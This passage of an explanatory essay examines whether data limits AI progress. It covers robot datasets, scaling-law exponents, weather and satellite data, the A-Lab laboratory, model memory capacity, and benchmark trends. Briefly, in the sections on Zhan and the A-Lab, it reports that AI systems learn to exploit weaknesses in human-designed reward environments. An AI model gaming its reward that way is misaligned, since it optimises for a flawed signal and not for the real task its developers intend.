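| Ambi Robotics | 200,000 | Deployed parcel-sorting machines |
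| Generalist AI | Over 500,000 | Wearable devices on people |
| Nvidia, Human-1M | 1,000,000 | Video with head and hand tracking |
| Dyna Robotics | Over 1,000,000 | First-person video of people |

ABC-130K, Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* (2025) and a tenth of Nvidia's collection are open to other developers. The million-hour collections contain no robot data.

Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train large vision-language models. The figure is plausible, since 15 trillion tokens of text would take about 91,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. The largest robot teleoperation dataset he knew of covered about one year, so he put the gap at 100,000-fold.

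A hundred thousand years is about 880 million hours, which is 44,000 times LingBot-VLA's 20,000 hours of robot data and about 900 times a million hours of human video. How much the gap has shrunk depends on whether video of people counts. Goldberg wouldn't count it, because he thinks that robots need video combined with motor commands and that software can't yet recover precise finger movements from ordinary video.

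Hours are also a crude measure. Nobody has shown that a robot needs as many hours of practice as a person would need to read the internet. Xiaomi's model, for instance, starts as an already trained vision-language model, so it doesn't have to learn what a cup is from robot data.

Closing the gap with human video would be expensive but possible. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, reported 270,000 hours of data and more than 10,000 new hours a week. At 10,000 hours a week, collecting 880 million hours would take about 1,700 years. But the company's total nearly doubled in the next five months, and if it kept growing at that rate, it would reach 880 million hours in about five years. Recording that much would take the equivalent of 440,000 people working full-time for a year. At 10 dollars an hour, their wages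 alone would be nearly 9 billion dollars, not much more than willdepue's estimate of what AI developers already spend on outside data each year.

### What more robot data achieves

More hours of data help only if they contain something new. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports a test of this that used over 40,000 demonstrations recorded with hand-held grippers and more than 15,000 trials on real robots. One task was to pour water from a bottle into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster, and another was to place a computer mouse on its pad.

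For each task, they recorded 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in the same room. They trained models on various subsets and tested them on eight unfamiliar objects. The average score was above 0.8 out of 1 with eight training objects and above 0.9 with 32. They then repeated the experiment with one object in 32 different places and found that new places were harder for the models than new objects. Performance improved roughly as a power law with the number of objects or places.

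Extra demonstrations with the same object soon added little. In the pouring task with 32 objects, 15 demonstrations per object were almost as good as 120. The researchers therefore recommend recording in about 32 places, with a different object and 50 demonstrations in each. With a plan like this, four people collected data for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, in one afternoon. The robots then succeeded about 90% of the time with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places.

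So an hour of data collection in a new kitchen is more useful than another hour in the old one. It also takes more work, because someone has to find the kitchen, get permission and go there. Each model in this study learned only one task. The researchers thought that a model that could also handle new tasks would need data from thousands of tasks.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) says that many recordings in large robot datasets are so similar that they act like repeated data. It adds that the usual measure of training compute leaves out the robots, the operators and the time spent putting objects back after each attempt.

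Larger collections of varied data do keep helping. Zheng and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video and measured how well the models predicted people's hand movements. The squared error followed

$$L=0.024-0.003\ln D.$$

The formula makes sense if $D$ is in thousands of hours. The paper says $D$ is in hours, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours. Each model was also trained on a small number of robot demonstrations. The average score on five difficult tasks, such as unscrewing a bottle cap, was then 0.30 for the model trained on the least video and 0.71 for the model trained on the most.

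The formula implies diminishing returns, although Zheng and colleagues report "no evidence" of them. Each doubling of the data lowers the error by the same amount, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours helps no more than going from 1,000 to 2,000. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because the formula predicts zero error at around 3 million hours and people's movements are never perfectly predictable. Rounding in the published constants makes that figure very uncertain, but Dyna Robotics and Nvidia may already have enough video to see the error fall more slowly than the formula predicts.

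Other teams have found similar gains:

- *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* reports that success rates on real robots rose steadily between 3,000 and 20,000 hours of robot data.
- Xiaomi's 5-billion-parameter model overfitted on 2,500 and on 5,000 hours, but not on 10,000 or 20,000. Adding data helped more than enlarging the model.
- Generalist AI found that prediction error fell as a power of the amount of data, while models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early.
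- Dyna Robotics claims that more human video raised success in precise manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80 and 90%.

Generalist AI's formula, $L=(D_c/D)^\alpha$, has no irreducible loss, so it too implies that a model with enough data could predict every movement. The company's later results are impressive but hard to attribute to data. Its GEN-1 model, from April 2026, used about one hour of robot data for each of a few tasks, such as folding boxes, and succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 64% for the previous model. But GEN-1 also had better training methods and more compute, and the company admits that GEN-1 didn't reach such rates on some other tasks.

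A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee a better robot. Zheng and colleagues found that lower error closely tracked better robot performance in models that differed only in how much video they had learned from. But the 2024 study found that error on held-out recordings often didn't match real-world performance, so it used scores from physical trials instead. Data that makes a robot more versatile also doesn't necessarily make it more precise. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats versatility and precision as largely separate, since manipulation data can still limit the precision of a robot that copes well with new situations.

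As compute increases, the need for data can grow more slowly for self-driving cars than for language models. *Physical AI* cites research on 500,000 hours of driving in which the best model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the best amount of data. If compute is proportional to the product of the two, a hundredfold increase in compute would require about six times as much driving data. For the same increase in compute, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about ten times as much text.

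All these laws describe training on recordings collected in advance. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that they don't cover a robot that keeps learning new skills after it is deployed, which is when the supply of data would come closest to being unlimited.

### Instruments and long records

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva produces more data than physicists can store. Inside ATLAS, one of its detectors, bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second. At roughly a megabyte per crossing, a complete record would fill 40 terabytes every second. Electronics therefore select which crossings to keep within a few millionths of a second, and software then narrows the selection to fewer than one crossing in 10,000.

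Most of the discarded collisions are of well-known kinds, so physicists would learn little from them. But physicists have to define in advance what counts as interesting, and an unexpected kind of event that meets none of their criteria is lost for good. Since 2024, physicists at CMS, another of the collider's detectors, have used a neural network to pick out collisions that look unusual. They also save shortened records of many collisions that they can't keep in full. At the collider, increasing storage or improving selection would help more than producing more collisions.

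*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on 39 years of global weather, with a snapshot every six hours. GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the paper's test measures. Each snapshot contains 227 values at about a million points, so the dataset has some 13 trillion numbers. But it has only 57,000 snapshots, each very similar to the one before, and they cover only 39 winters.

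Those 39 years run from 1979, when satellites began to provide much better coverage, to 2017. Older records exist but are less reliable, and each additional year of data takes a year to collect. The record also combines observations with output from a physics-based model, which meteorologists use to fill the gaps between measurements, so GraphCast learned partly from equations that people already knew.

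A short record matters most for rare events. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all strong tropical cyclones from the training data of another weather model, FourCastNet. The model then failed to predict the strongest storms. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, the model could still predict them there because its training data included similar storms from elsewhere. A model can therefore make up for a gap in one region's record, but only if the event has happened somewhere else.

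*EarthPT* (Smith, Fleming and Geach, 2023) makes one of the boldest claims about scientific data: that Earth observation could supply quadrillions of tokens, so there is no data limit on models like the one it describes. That model has 700 million parameters and learned from satellite measurements how the light reflected by each patch of ground changes over time. It predicted an index of plant growth five months ahead with a typical error of 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, and did better than simple averages of past seasons.

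The number is realistic. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, with pixels 10 metres across. The world's land has about $1.5\times10^{12}$ such pixels, so ten years of images give

$$1.5\times10^{12}\times73\times10\approx1.1\times10^{15}$$

pixel measurements, or about a quadrillion before removing clouds. That is roughly twice the number of text tokens on the indexed web.

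But this conclusion assumes, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, that satellite data follows scaling laws like those for language. There is reason to doubt this, because satellite data can be repetitive. The thousands of pixels that show a wheat field change together as the wheat ripens, and they change in much the same way every summer. A quadrillion satellite measurements may therefore contain much less structure than a quadrillion words.

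Smith and colleagues ran a partial test in *AstroPT* (2024), using telescope images of 8.6 million galaxies instead of satellite images. They trained models with between 1 million and 2.1 billion parameters. As the models grew, their loss followed a curve similar to that of language models and then levelled off, and their usefulness for other astronomical tasks stopped improving at about the same size. The result shows that a large archive alone doesn't keep bigger models improving, but it doesn't show whether more galaxies would have helped, because the dataset stayed the same size.

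### Learning from the results of actions

An AI system that can act can look for the data it lacks, rather than relying on archives of what somebody chose to observe. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that AI systems will come to learn mainly from data they gather by acting. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a reward that depends on the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked.

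Silver and Sutton think that imitating people can't take a system much beyond what people already know. They propose systems that learn over months or years from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements instead of human ratings. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a system that designs materials could learn from their measured strength. The data would improve as the system improved, because a more capable system would try more difficult things.

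Silver and Sutton's main example of success is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with software that checks proofs. But this software is fast and cheap to run, while getting results from a factory or hospital is slower and more expensive. Silver and Sutton recognise this, and suggest that the time needed to act in the physical world and see the results could slow AI progress.

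In *The RL Environment Land Grab*, the investor Brian Zhan makes a similar case for physical rewards. He argues that people who rate an AI system's work "form opinions, not measurements", and that systems can learn to exploit weaknesses in environments that people design. He names Periodic Labs as a start-up that uses experiments to provide the reward instead.

### How much one trial can teach

A reward from the real world may be reliable and still contain very little information. By Shannon's entropy formula, a pass-or-fail result provides at most 1 bit on average, and it reaches that maximum only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1% or 99%, it provides 0.08 bits.

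A beginner therefore learns almost nothing from pass-or-fail results. In 2017, Understanding AI recounts, researchers tried to teach a simulated robot hand to hammer a nail. Training failed when the only reward was for finishing the task, because random movements almost never drive in a nail. With extra points for steps such as touching the hammer, the hand learned the task in 50 hours. It took about six hours with 25 human demonstrations. Demonstrations help because they show what to do at every moment, whereas a reward at the end only indicates whether thousands of movements together succeeded.

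A robot that rarely fails also learns little from pass-or-fail results. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has sorted 100 million parcels in about 200,000 hours of machine time, or 500 an hour. Goldberg says the machines drop a parcel a few times an hour. At three drops an hour, each result provides about 0.05 bits of information, and the outcomes of all 100 million attempts would fit into less than a megabyte. The images and movements recorded during sorting contain far more information, so a company that logged only successes and failures would discard nearly all of it.

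A full measurement can provide much more per trial. Suppose that a chemist can predict the melting point of a new compound with a typical error of $s$ degrees, and a thermometer has a typical error of $n$ degrees. If both errors follow a bell curve, the measurement provides

$$I=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{s^2}{n^2}\right)$$

bits. With $s=50$ and $n=0.5$, that is 6.6 bits. Asking only whether the compound melts above a certain temperature would provide at most one.

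Instruments that measure many things at once provide even more information. For example, a powdered crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. If a pattern had 30 peaks and the instrument measured the position and height of each as precisely as the thermometer in the example measured temperature, it would provide up to about 400 bits. The true amount would be lower because the peaks aren't independent, and some of the information would describe quirks of the sample that don't help predict the next sample.

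The choice of trials also matters. If exactly one of 1,000 substances speeds up a reaction, testing them one at a time takes about 500 trials on average, since each negative result rules out only one candidate. A chemist could instead number the substances from 0 to 999 in binary, which takes ten digits, and test ten mixtures. The first contains every substance whose first digit is 1, the second every substance whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each result shows whether the matching digit of the active substance's number is 1 or 0, so the ten results together identify it. This works only if the substances don't interfere with each other, but then each trial is about 50 times as informative. No method using pass-or-fail tests could reliably find the substance in fewer than ten trials.

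### Nature as the training environment

Periodic Labs plans to combine these ideas by having AI systems propose materials, having robots make and measure them, and using the results as the reward. Its launch statement describes nature as the environment in which the system learns. The best evidence on whether this plan can work comes from an earlier project.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley. Co-author Ekin Dogus Cubuk later co-founded Periodic. Software selected 58 compounds that calculations predicted to be stable but that the team believed nobody had made. The laboratory chose recipes based on published ones, mixed and heated the powders, and identified the products from their X-ray patterns. When a recipe failed, the software proposed another. The team reported that the laboratory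 made 41 of the compounds in 17 days.

In 17 days, the laboratory tried 355 recipes, and about 37% of them worked. Recorded only as pass or fail, those results contain about 340 bits of information, less than one very good X-ray pattern might contain. Most of the information therefore had to come from the X-ray patterns, and other chemists soon questioned how the software had read them. Leeman and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They argued that in many cases it had made known compounds in which different metal atoms were mixed at random, while the predictions had assumed that each metal had its own fixed place.

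The laboratory showed that robots can run such experiments day and night. But the reward came from software that interpreted a measurement, and the software could be wrong. A system trained on that reward would have learned to repeat the software's mistakes, much as systems learn to exploit the man-made environments that Zhan criticises.

### Whether a more capable system would need fewer experiments

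In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asks what would limit millions of copies of an AI system that is better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. One limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished. Another is missing data. Amodei points out that particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them, and he doubts that greater intelligence would help much.

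He nevertheless expects such systems to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He thinks a few discoveries, often new ways to measure or change living things, have driven much of the progress in biology, and that more capable researchers could make such discoveries faster. They would also design better experiments and find ways around some of the delays. He doesn't expect progress to become a hundred times faster, because the remaining experiments would still take time.

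Choosing experiments well can save a lot of money. King and colleagues (2004), in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, built a system to work out what certain yeast genes do. It grew strains that each lacked one gene, added different nutrients and measured the strains' growth. It chose each experiment based on its cost and how well the result would distinguish between the remaining explanations. For the same accuracy, this method cost a hundredth as much as choosing experiments at random and a third as much as always choosing the cheapest one.

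The comparison with random choices exaggerates the benefit, because no competent biologist chooses experiments at random. The system did only about as well as people. It also started with a list of possible explanations that included the right one. A system can't calculate which experiment would reveal the right explanation if nobody has thought of that explanation.

Choosing experiments better reduces the number needed, but it doesn't shorten each one. To find out whether a drug improves survival after five years, doctors have to wait five years, however well they design the trial. They could measure an early sign of the disease instead, but they would first need enough completed trials to know that the sign reliably predicts survival.

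## Whether capability levels off before any theoretical bound

A developer with unlimited data and money might still find that a model had stopped improving. People in AI use the word "saturation" for several different situations, and one can occur without the others:

- A model's loss gets close to the irreducible loss, so hardly anything is left to learn from that kind of data.
- Each doubling of data or compute still lowers the loss, but by less than the doubling before.
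- Models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly.
- Models stop getting better at the tasks people want them to do.

### Scores, loss and capability

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, is a recent example of a benchmark that models saturated before their capability levelled off. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, according to the outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

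A model that can solve problems too hard for Astra still can't score more than 43 out of 43, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between such models. Mathematicians still have plenty of unsolved problems, however. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released. OpenAI cautioned that results without a machine-checked proof could contain errors, so the manuscripts are weaker evidence than a test score.

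Benchmark scores can also level off below 100% while models keep improving, because a model gets no credit for solving a problem whose official answer is wrong. Epoch AI's corrections addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems.

Loss is also an imperfect guide to capability. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026) describes what happens when a model trains on random web pages. At first, better prediction also improves the model's mathematics, because some of the pages contain mathematics. Later, most of what remains to be learned is gossip, news and the style of particular forums, so the loss keeps falling with hardly any benefit for mathematics. Difficult material isn't especially hard to predict, either. A mathematics textbook follows a logical structure, while a blogger may change the subject or mention a friend's name at any moment. Beren presents this as practical experience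 from training models, not as a proven theory.

Conversely, a small improvement can make a model much more useful. willdepue argues that a dataset that adds one percentage point can justify a high price if it lets a system do a whole job instead of 99% of it. Suppose a job has 100 steps and every one must succeed. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job in 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it finishes in 90% of attempts.

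### How much a model can store

Beren lists three things that can stop a model from learning more: it may run out of room for new patterns, it may run out of new data, or the corrections from each batch may become so noisy that it forgets as much as it learns. Beren compares training to taking a photograph through a telescope, where model size is the telescope's width and the amount of data is the exposure time. Increasing either brings out finer detail.

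In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information language models can store. They trained small models on random tokens, which contain no patterns, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities and therefore carried 11 bits, so a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704 bits. If a sequence could be encoded in 500 bits using a trained model's predictions, the model must have stored the other 204.

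The researchers added up the bits the model had stored across the whole dataset, then repeated the experiment with larger datasets. The total rose until the model could store no more, then stayed level at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice as many digits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

If the same rate holds for much larger models, one with 10 trillion parameters can store

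$$\frac{10^{13}\times3.6\ \text{bits}}{8\ \text{bits per byte}}=4.5\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes},$$

or 4.5 terabytes. That is about a four-hundredth of the text on the indexed web, and nothing at all compared with Lloyd's $10^{90}$ bits. Such a model would fill up long before anyone had recorded a noticeable part of the world.

The rate is uncertain. A model with 10 trillion parameters would be 500,000 times larger than the largest model in these experiments, which had 20 million. Morris and colleagues call their result a lower bound, because training may not find the most compact way to store the data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar experiment, in which models memorised random labels. At that rate, 10 trillion parameters would hold about 1 terabyte.

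A full model can still learn, however. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of room. With more text, they memorised less and got better at predicting passages they had never seen. This may be because a model that can't store every passage separately has to store what the passages have in common. For example, a thousand accounts of dropped cups take up much less space once the model has learned that dropped cups tend to break.

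So it makes more sense to compare a model's storage with the structure in the data than with the raw data. The formula based on the work of Finzi and colleagues gives 11 gigabytes of structure for a trillion tokens of text, and about 300 gigabytes for the roughly 100 trillion unique tokens of usable public text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with around 660 billion parameters could hold those 300 gigabytes, and one with 10 trillion parameters could hold the structure in some 4,500 trillion tokens. These estimates are very rough, since they extend the formula far beyond the experiments and assume that a model can pack patterns as tightly as random bits. But they suggest that storage doesn't limit learning from text. It could become a limit if physical data contains far more structure.

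A model's limited size also adds loss that more data can't remove. The scaling-law constants from Qin and colleagues put this loss at 0.67 nats for a model with 600 million parameters, the largest they trained, and at 0.08 nats for one with a trillion. The trillion-parameter figure is more than twice the loss due to limited data for that model with 15 trillion training tokens. If the law holds at that size, a developer could reduce loss more by enlarging the model than by adding any amount of new text.

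Storage limits a particular model rather than AI systems in general. Developers can add parameters, and a model that can search a database doesn't have to keep every fact in its own parameters.

### How much data it takes to halve the loss

If the part of the loss due to limited data falls as $D^{-\beta}$, where $D$ is the amount of data, then halving that part takes $2^{1/\beta}$ times as much data. A small change in $\beta$ therefore greatly changes the amount of data needed.

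Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated the exponent from the text itself, without fitting it to the loss of trained models at different data sizes. Their theory concerns how far back in a text a model can find useful clues. The link between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-c}$. A model can learn such a link only if it stands out from chance coincidences in the training data, which shrink as $1/\sqrt{D}$. The greatest usable distance is therefore

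$$n^*\propto D^{1/(2c)}.$$

Seeing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty falls towards its minimum as $n^{-g}$. Putting the two together, the reducible loss should fall as

$$D^{-g/(2c)}.$$

The researchers measured $c$ by counting pairs of tokens, and $g$ from how much the predictions of well-trained models improved with more context. For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, $g=0.325$ and $c=0.88$, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Ten times as many stories should let a model use clues from 3.7 times as far back. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141. The losses of models that the team trained from scratch fell at about the predicted rates on both datasets.

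The table compares these exponents with two from fits to web text. The last column assumes that training data keeps growing 2.4-fold a year.

| Source of the exponent | $\beta$ | Data needed to halve the reducible loss | Years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, web text | 0.435 | 4.9 times as much | 1.8 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, web text | 0.366 | 6.7 times | 2.2 |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, TinyStories | 0.185 | 42 times | 4.3 |
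| Cagnetta and colleagues, Wikipedia | 0.141 | 136 times | 5.6 |

The gap in data requirements widens each time the reducible loss is halved. Cutting that loss to an eighth takes about 120 times as much data with the highest exponent, and 2.5 million times as much with the lowest. The loss keeps falling in both cases as data is added. But with a low exponent, the next noticeable improvement can cost more than any developer is willing to pay, which has much the same effect as a limit.

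The low exponents may not apply to the largest models. In the experiments by Cagnetta and colleagues, models could use clues from at most a few tens of tokens back, while current models can take in more than 100,000 tokens at once. The team also leaves open whether another design could learn faster from the same text.

### Why the loss falls as a power law

Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed an older theory in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. A photograph contains millions of pixel values, but most combinations of values look like static. If every photograph in a dataset showed the same ball, a few numbers for the ball's position and the lighting would describe each one. Sharma and Kaplan call the number of such quantities the intrinsic dimension, $d$.

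In their theory, a neural network divides the space of possible inputs into small regions and uses a simple straight-line approximation in each. If the regions have width $s$, filling the space takes about $s^{-d}$ of them, and the number of parameters $N$ has to grow in proportion. The error of a straight-line approximation shrinks as $s^2$. The loss depends on the square of the error, so it shrinks as $s^4$, and therefore

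$$L\propto N^{-4/d}.$$

For image classifiers, researchers had measured an exponent of about 0.5, which corresponds to 8 dimensions, so halving the loss takes four times as many parameters. For language models, the measured exponent of 0.076 corresponds to 53 dimensions, and halving the loss takes more than 9,000 times as many parameters. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) attributes the exponent for the amount of data to the same dimension.

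The theory fits language only loosely. When Sharma and Kaplan estimated the dimension directly from the internal signals of language models, they got at least 90 instead of 53. They had allowed for this by treating $4/d$ as a minimum, since the loss can fall faster if the data has a simple structure the network can exploit.

If Sharma and Kaplan are right, gains from varied data should be slow but last a very long time. Halving the width of the regions takes $2^d$ times as many parameters, so when the number of dimensions $d$ is large, the power law can continue over an enormous range of model sizes. They expect it to end when the model overfits a finite dataset or when only noise is left to predict. It could also end because the remaining detail lies in extra dimensions that only a far larger model could resolve. A model trained on video of a pendulum would almost immediately have only noise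 left to predict, while one trained on footage from thousands of kitchens would keep improving for much longer.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) start from separate skills instead. They suppose that predicting text depends on a long list of facts and abilities, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. Some quanta, such as knowing that a sentence ends with a full stop, are useful all the time, and others hardly ever. If the $k$-th most common quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, a model that has learned the $n$ most common quanta has a reducible loss proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$.

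To learn a quantum, the model needs to see some minimum number of examples. With more data, rarer quanta pass this threshold, and the number learned grows as

$$n\propto D^{1/(\alpha+1)}.$$

Michaud and colleagues measured $\alpha$ at about 0.083 for a family of language models. At that value, ten times as much data would let a model learn more than eight times as many quanta but lower the reducible loss by only 16%, because the new quanta are rarely needed. Someone who judged the model by its loss would think it had nearly saturated, even though most of its quanta were new.

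Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 small artificial puzzles, some much more common than others. The average loss fell smoothly as they added data, but the network made no progress on any individual puzzle until it had enough examples, and then learned to solve it quite suddenly. In real language, however, predictions of most words improved at several different model sizes. They take this as a sign that predicting one word can require several quanta.

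Xu and colleagues use this theory to explain why repeating training text helps less and less. Training on the same text ten times adds no new examples of a rare skill. They also point out that a larger model is of little use if its training data contains too few examples of the skills it still lacks.

But the theory underestimates how quickly loss falls with more data. It predicts that the exponent for data should be $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the exponent for model size. Qin and colleagues measured 0.283 for model size, which implies 0.22 for data, but they measured 0.435. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the theory accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps.

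The two theories may describe different kinds of data. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* derives both from a single model from physics. In that model, a dataset forms either one large connected surface, as Sharma and Kaplan assume, or many separate clusters of very unequal size, which correspond to the quanta in the other theory.

If Michaud and colleagues are even roughly right, the choice of data matters more than the total amount. Suppose a model needs 1,000 examples to learn a skill. If the skill comes up once in 10 billion tokens of web text, the model needs 10 trillion tokens to learn it. In a collection where the skill comes up once in 10,000 tokens, 10 million would be enough. Beren thinks selecting data in this way accounts for much of the recent progress in AI, and helps explain why some tiny models now do better than huge ones from a few years ago. Physical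 data could help in the same way, by providing many examples of things people rarely write down, such as how hard to grip a wet glass.

### Whether a better reasoner would need less data

Some people think current systems have plenty of data but use it poorly. The best-known argument is *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. It is set on an Earth where people as gifted as Einstein are common. One day the stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern that encodes bits. After a month and a half, astronomers have received 4.2 million bits, about half a megabyte.

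People work out that the bits form a picture of a world with more dimensions than ours. Two more pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and from these they deduce most of that world's physics. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the evidence available to him. He writes that a superintelligent AI with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. The AI might not consider it the most likely theory, but it would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration".

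Yudkowsky accepts a limit on what anyone can learn from an observation. One bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. It therefore takes about 10 bits to single out a theory that starts with a probability of one in a thousand, and about 1,000 bits for one that starts at $2^{-1000}$. But a single video frame contains millions of bits, and the basic laws of physics are short. Solomonoff's bound on an ideal learner's errors also suggests that simple laws take little data to learn.

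The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied in 2023 that most of those millions of bits are useless for this purpose because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Twenty frames would be enough for an AI to work out that the apple falls with constant acceleration, and the 21st would add nothing new about gravity.

The video contains no evidence that masses attract each other. titotal considers two 100-gram apples half a metre apart and calculates that in 10 seconds their gravity would draw them together by about the width of an atom. titotal seems to have used the force as the acceleration without dividing by the mass, and the correct distance is about 1.3 nanometres, roughly 13 times as much. But if each pixel covered a millimetre, this movement would still be only about a millionth of a pixel. A light breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times as much force as the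 other apple's gravity.

In the 18th century, Henry Cavendish needed a purpose-built apparatus to measure the gravitational attraction between objects, with heavy lead balls, an extremely sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. To tell general relativity apart from Newton's theory, astronomers had to find a tiny drift in the orbit of Mercury and photograph starlight bending around the Sun during an eclipse.

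An AI that saw only the apple could also choose simpler explanations, such as that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship or that the ground pulls on everything with the same force. titotal illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made without either theory of gravity. An AI that deduced general relativity from these pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

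Bayes' rule makes it possible to check both arguments. For two theories $A$ and $B$ and an observation $x$,

$$\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(B\mid x)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)}.$$

The left side gives the odds between the theories after the observation, and the first fraction on the right gives the odds before it. If both theories predict falling apples equally well, the last fraction is 1, so even a million more frames of falling apples wouldn't change the odds.

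Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim passes this test. General relativity fits the three frames, so an AI that considered every short theory would have it on its list. But it would have been on the list before the AI saw any apple, along with countless other theories that fit just as well. An ideal reasoner could rank them by simplicity, and might even find general relativity simpler than Newton's theory, but that ranking wouldn't come from the video either. titotal rightly rejects the stronger claim that the AI would have good reason to believe general relativity.

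Yudkowsky's own story supports titotal here, because seeing a new kind of thing helped, while more of the same added almost nothing. After the first picture, brilliant people worked for years and still had two rival theories. The second picture showed objects moving, and its first 128 bits were enough to eliminate one theory. The third showed how the motion changed, which led to a major revision of the equations. The fourth added little, and the next three looked just as expected.

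Developers could make progress for years without new text if better learning methods closed part of the gap between how much data models and people need. Language models need far more words than children do, and willdepue notes that a person can learn a subject from one textbook where a model may need the equivalent of hundreds. But willdepue also writes that "even arbitrary data efficiency can't replace data that just doesn't exist". If the existing records fit several theories about how a protein folds or why a battery fails, somebody has to make a measurement for which the theories predict different results.

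### The record from 2024 to 2026

So far, capability shows no clear sign of levelling off. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. The best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that since April 2024 the best score had grown by roughly 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before. A later estimate, with data up to the start of September 2026, is 14 points a year.

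This happened while Sutskever and others were warning that text was running out, but several other things were improving at the same time. willdepue gives much of the credit to reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems, where software can check the answers. Developers found many of these problems online, so the internet provided a second source of training material after the first began to run short. o1 and later "reasoning" models also do far more computation before they answer. Beren emphasises better data selection, along with examples that developers buy from human experts or generate with AI.

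The acceleration began at about the time when developers turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but they were also using more compute and better data. Because the index gives each model only one score, we can't use it to separate the effects of these changes. It would be wrong to credit the whole rise to larger supplies of text or to conclude that text no longer matters.

The index may also overstate progress outside mathematics and coding. Most benchmarks need questions whose answers can be checked, and reinforcement learning works best on those tasks. In his September 2026 essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam looked at OpenAI's results on real research tasks and found them flat.

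METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task takes a skilled person when a model can complete it half the time. Its January 2026 table gives 214 minutes for GPT-5. In May 2026, METR reported at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current set has too few tasks that can test such models. As with FrontierMath, the test reached its limit before any levelling off appeared.

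### What forecasters expect

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum of his series on AI and compute. One reason to expect this is that the index has risen by a fairly steady number of points a year while training compute for frontier language models grew about fivefold a year. If steady gains depend on exponential growth in spending, they will slow when that growth slows. willdepue adds that developers are "quickly running dry of hard tasks" for reinforcement learning, which would bring back the data shortage in a new form.

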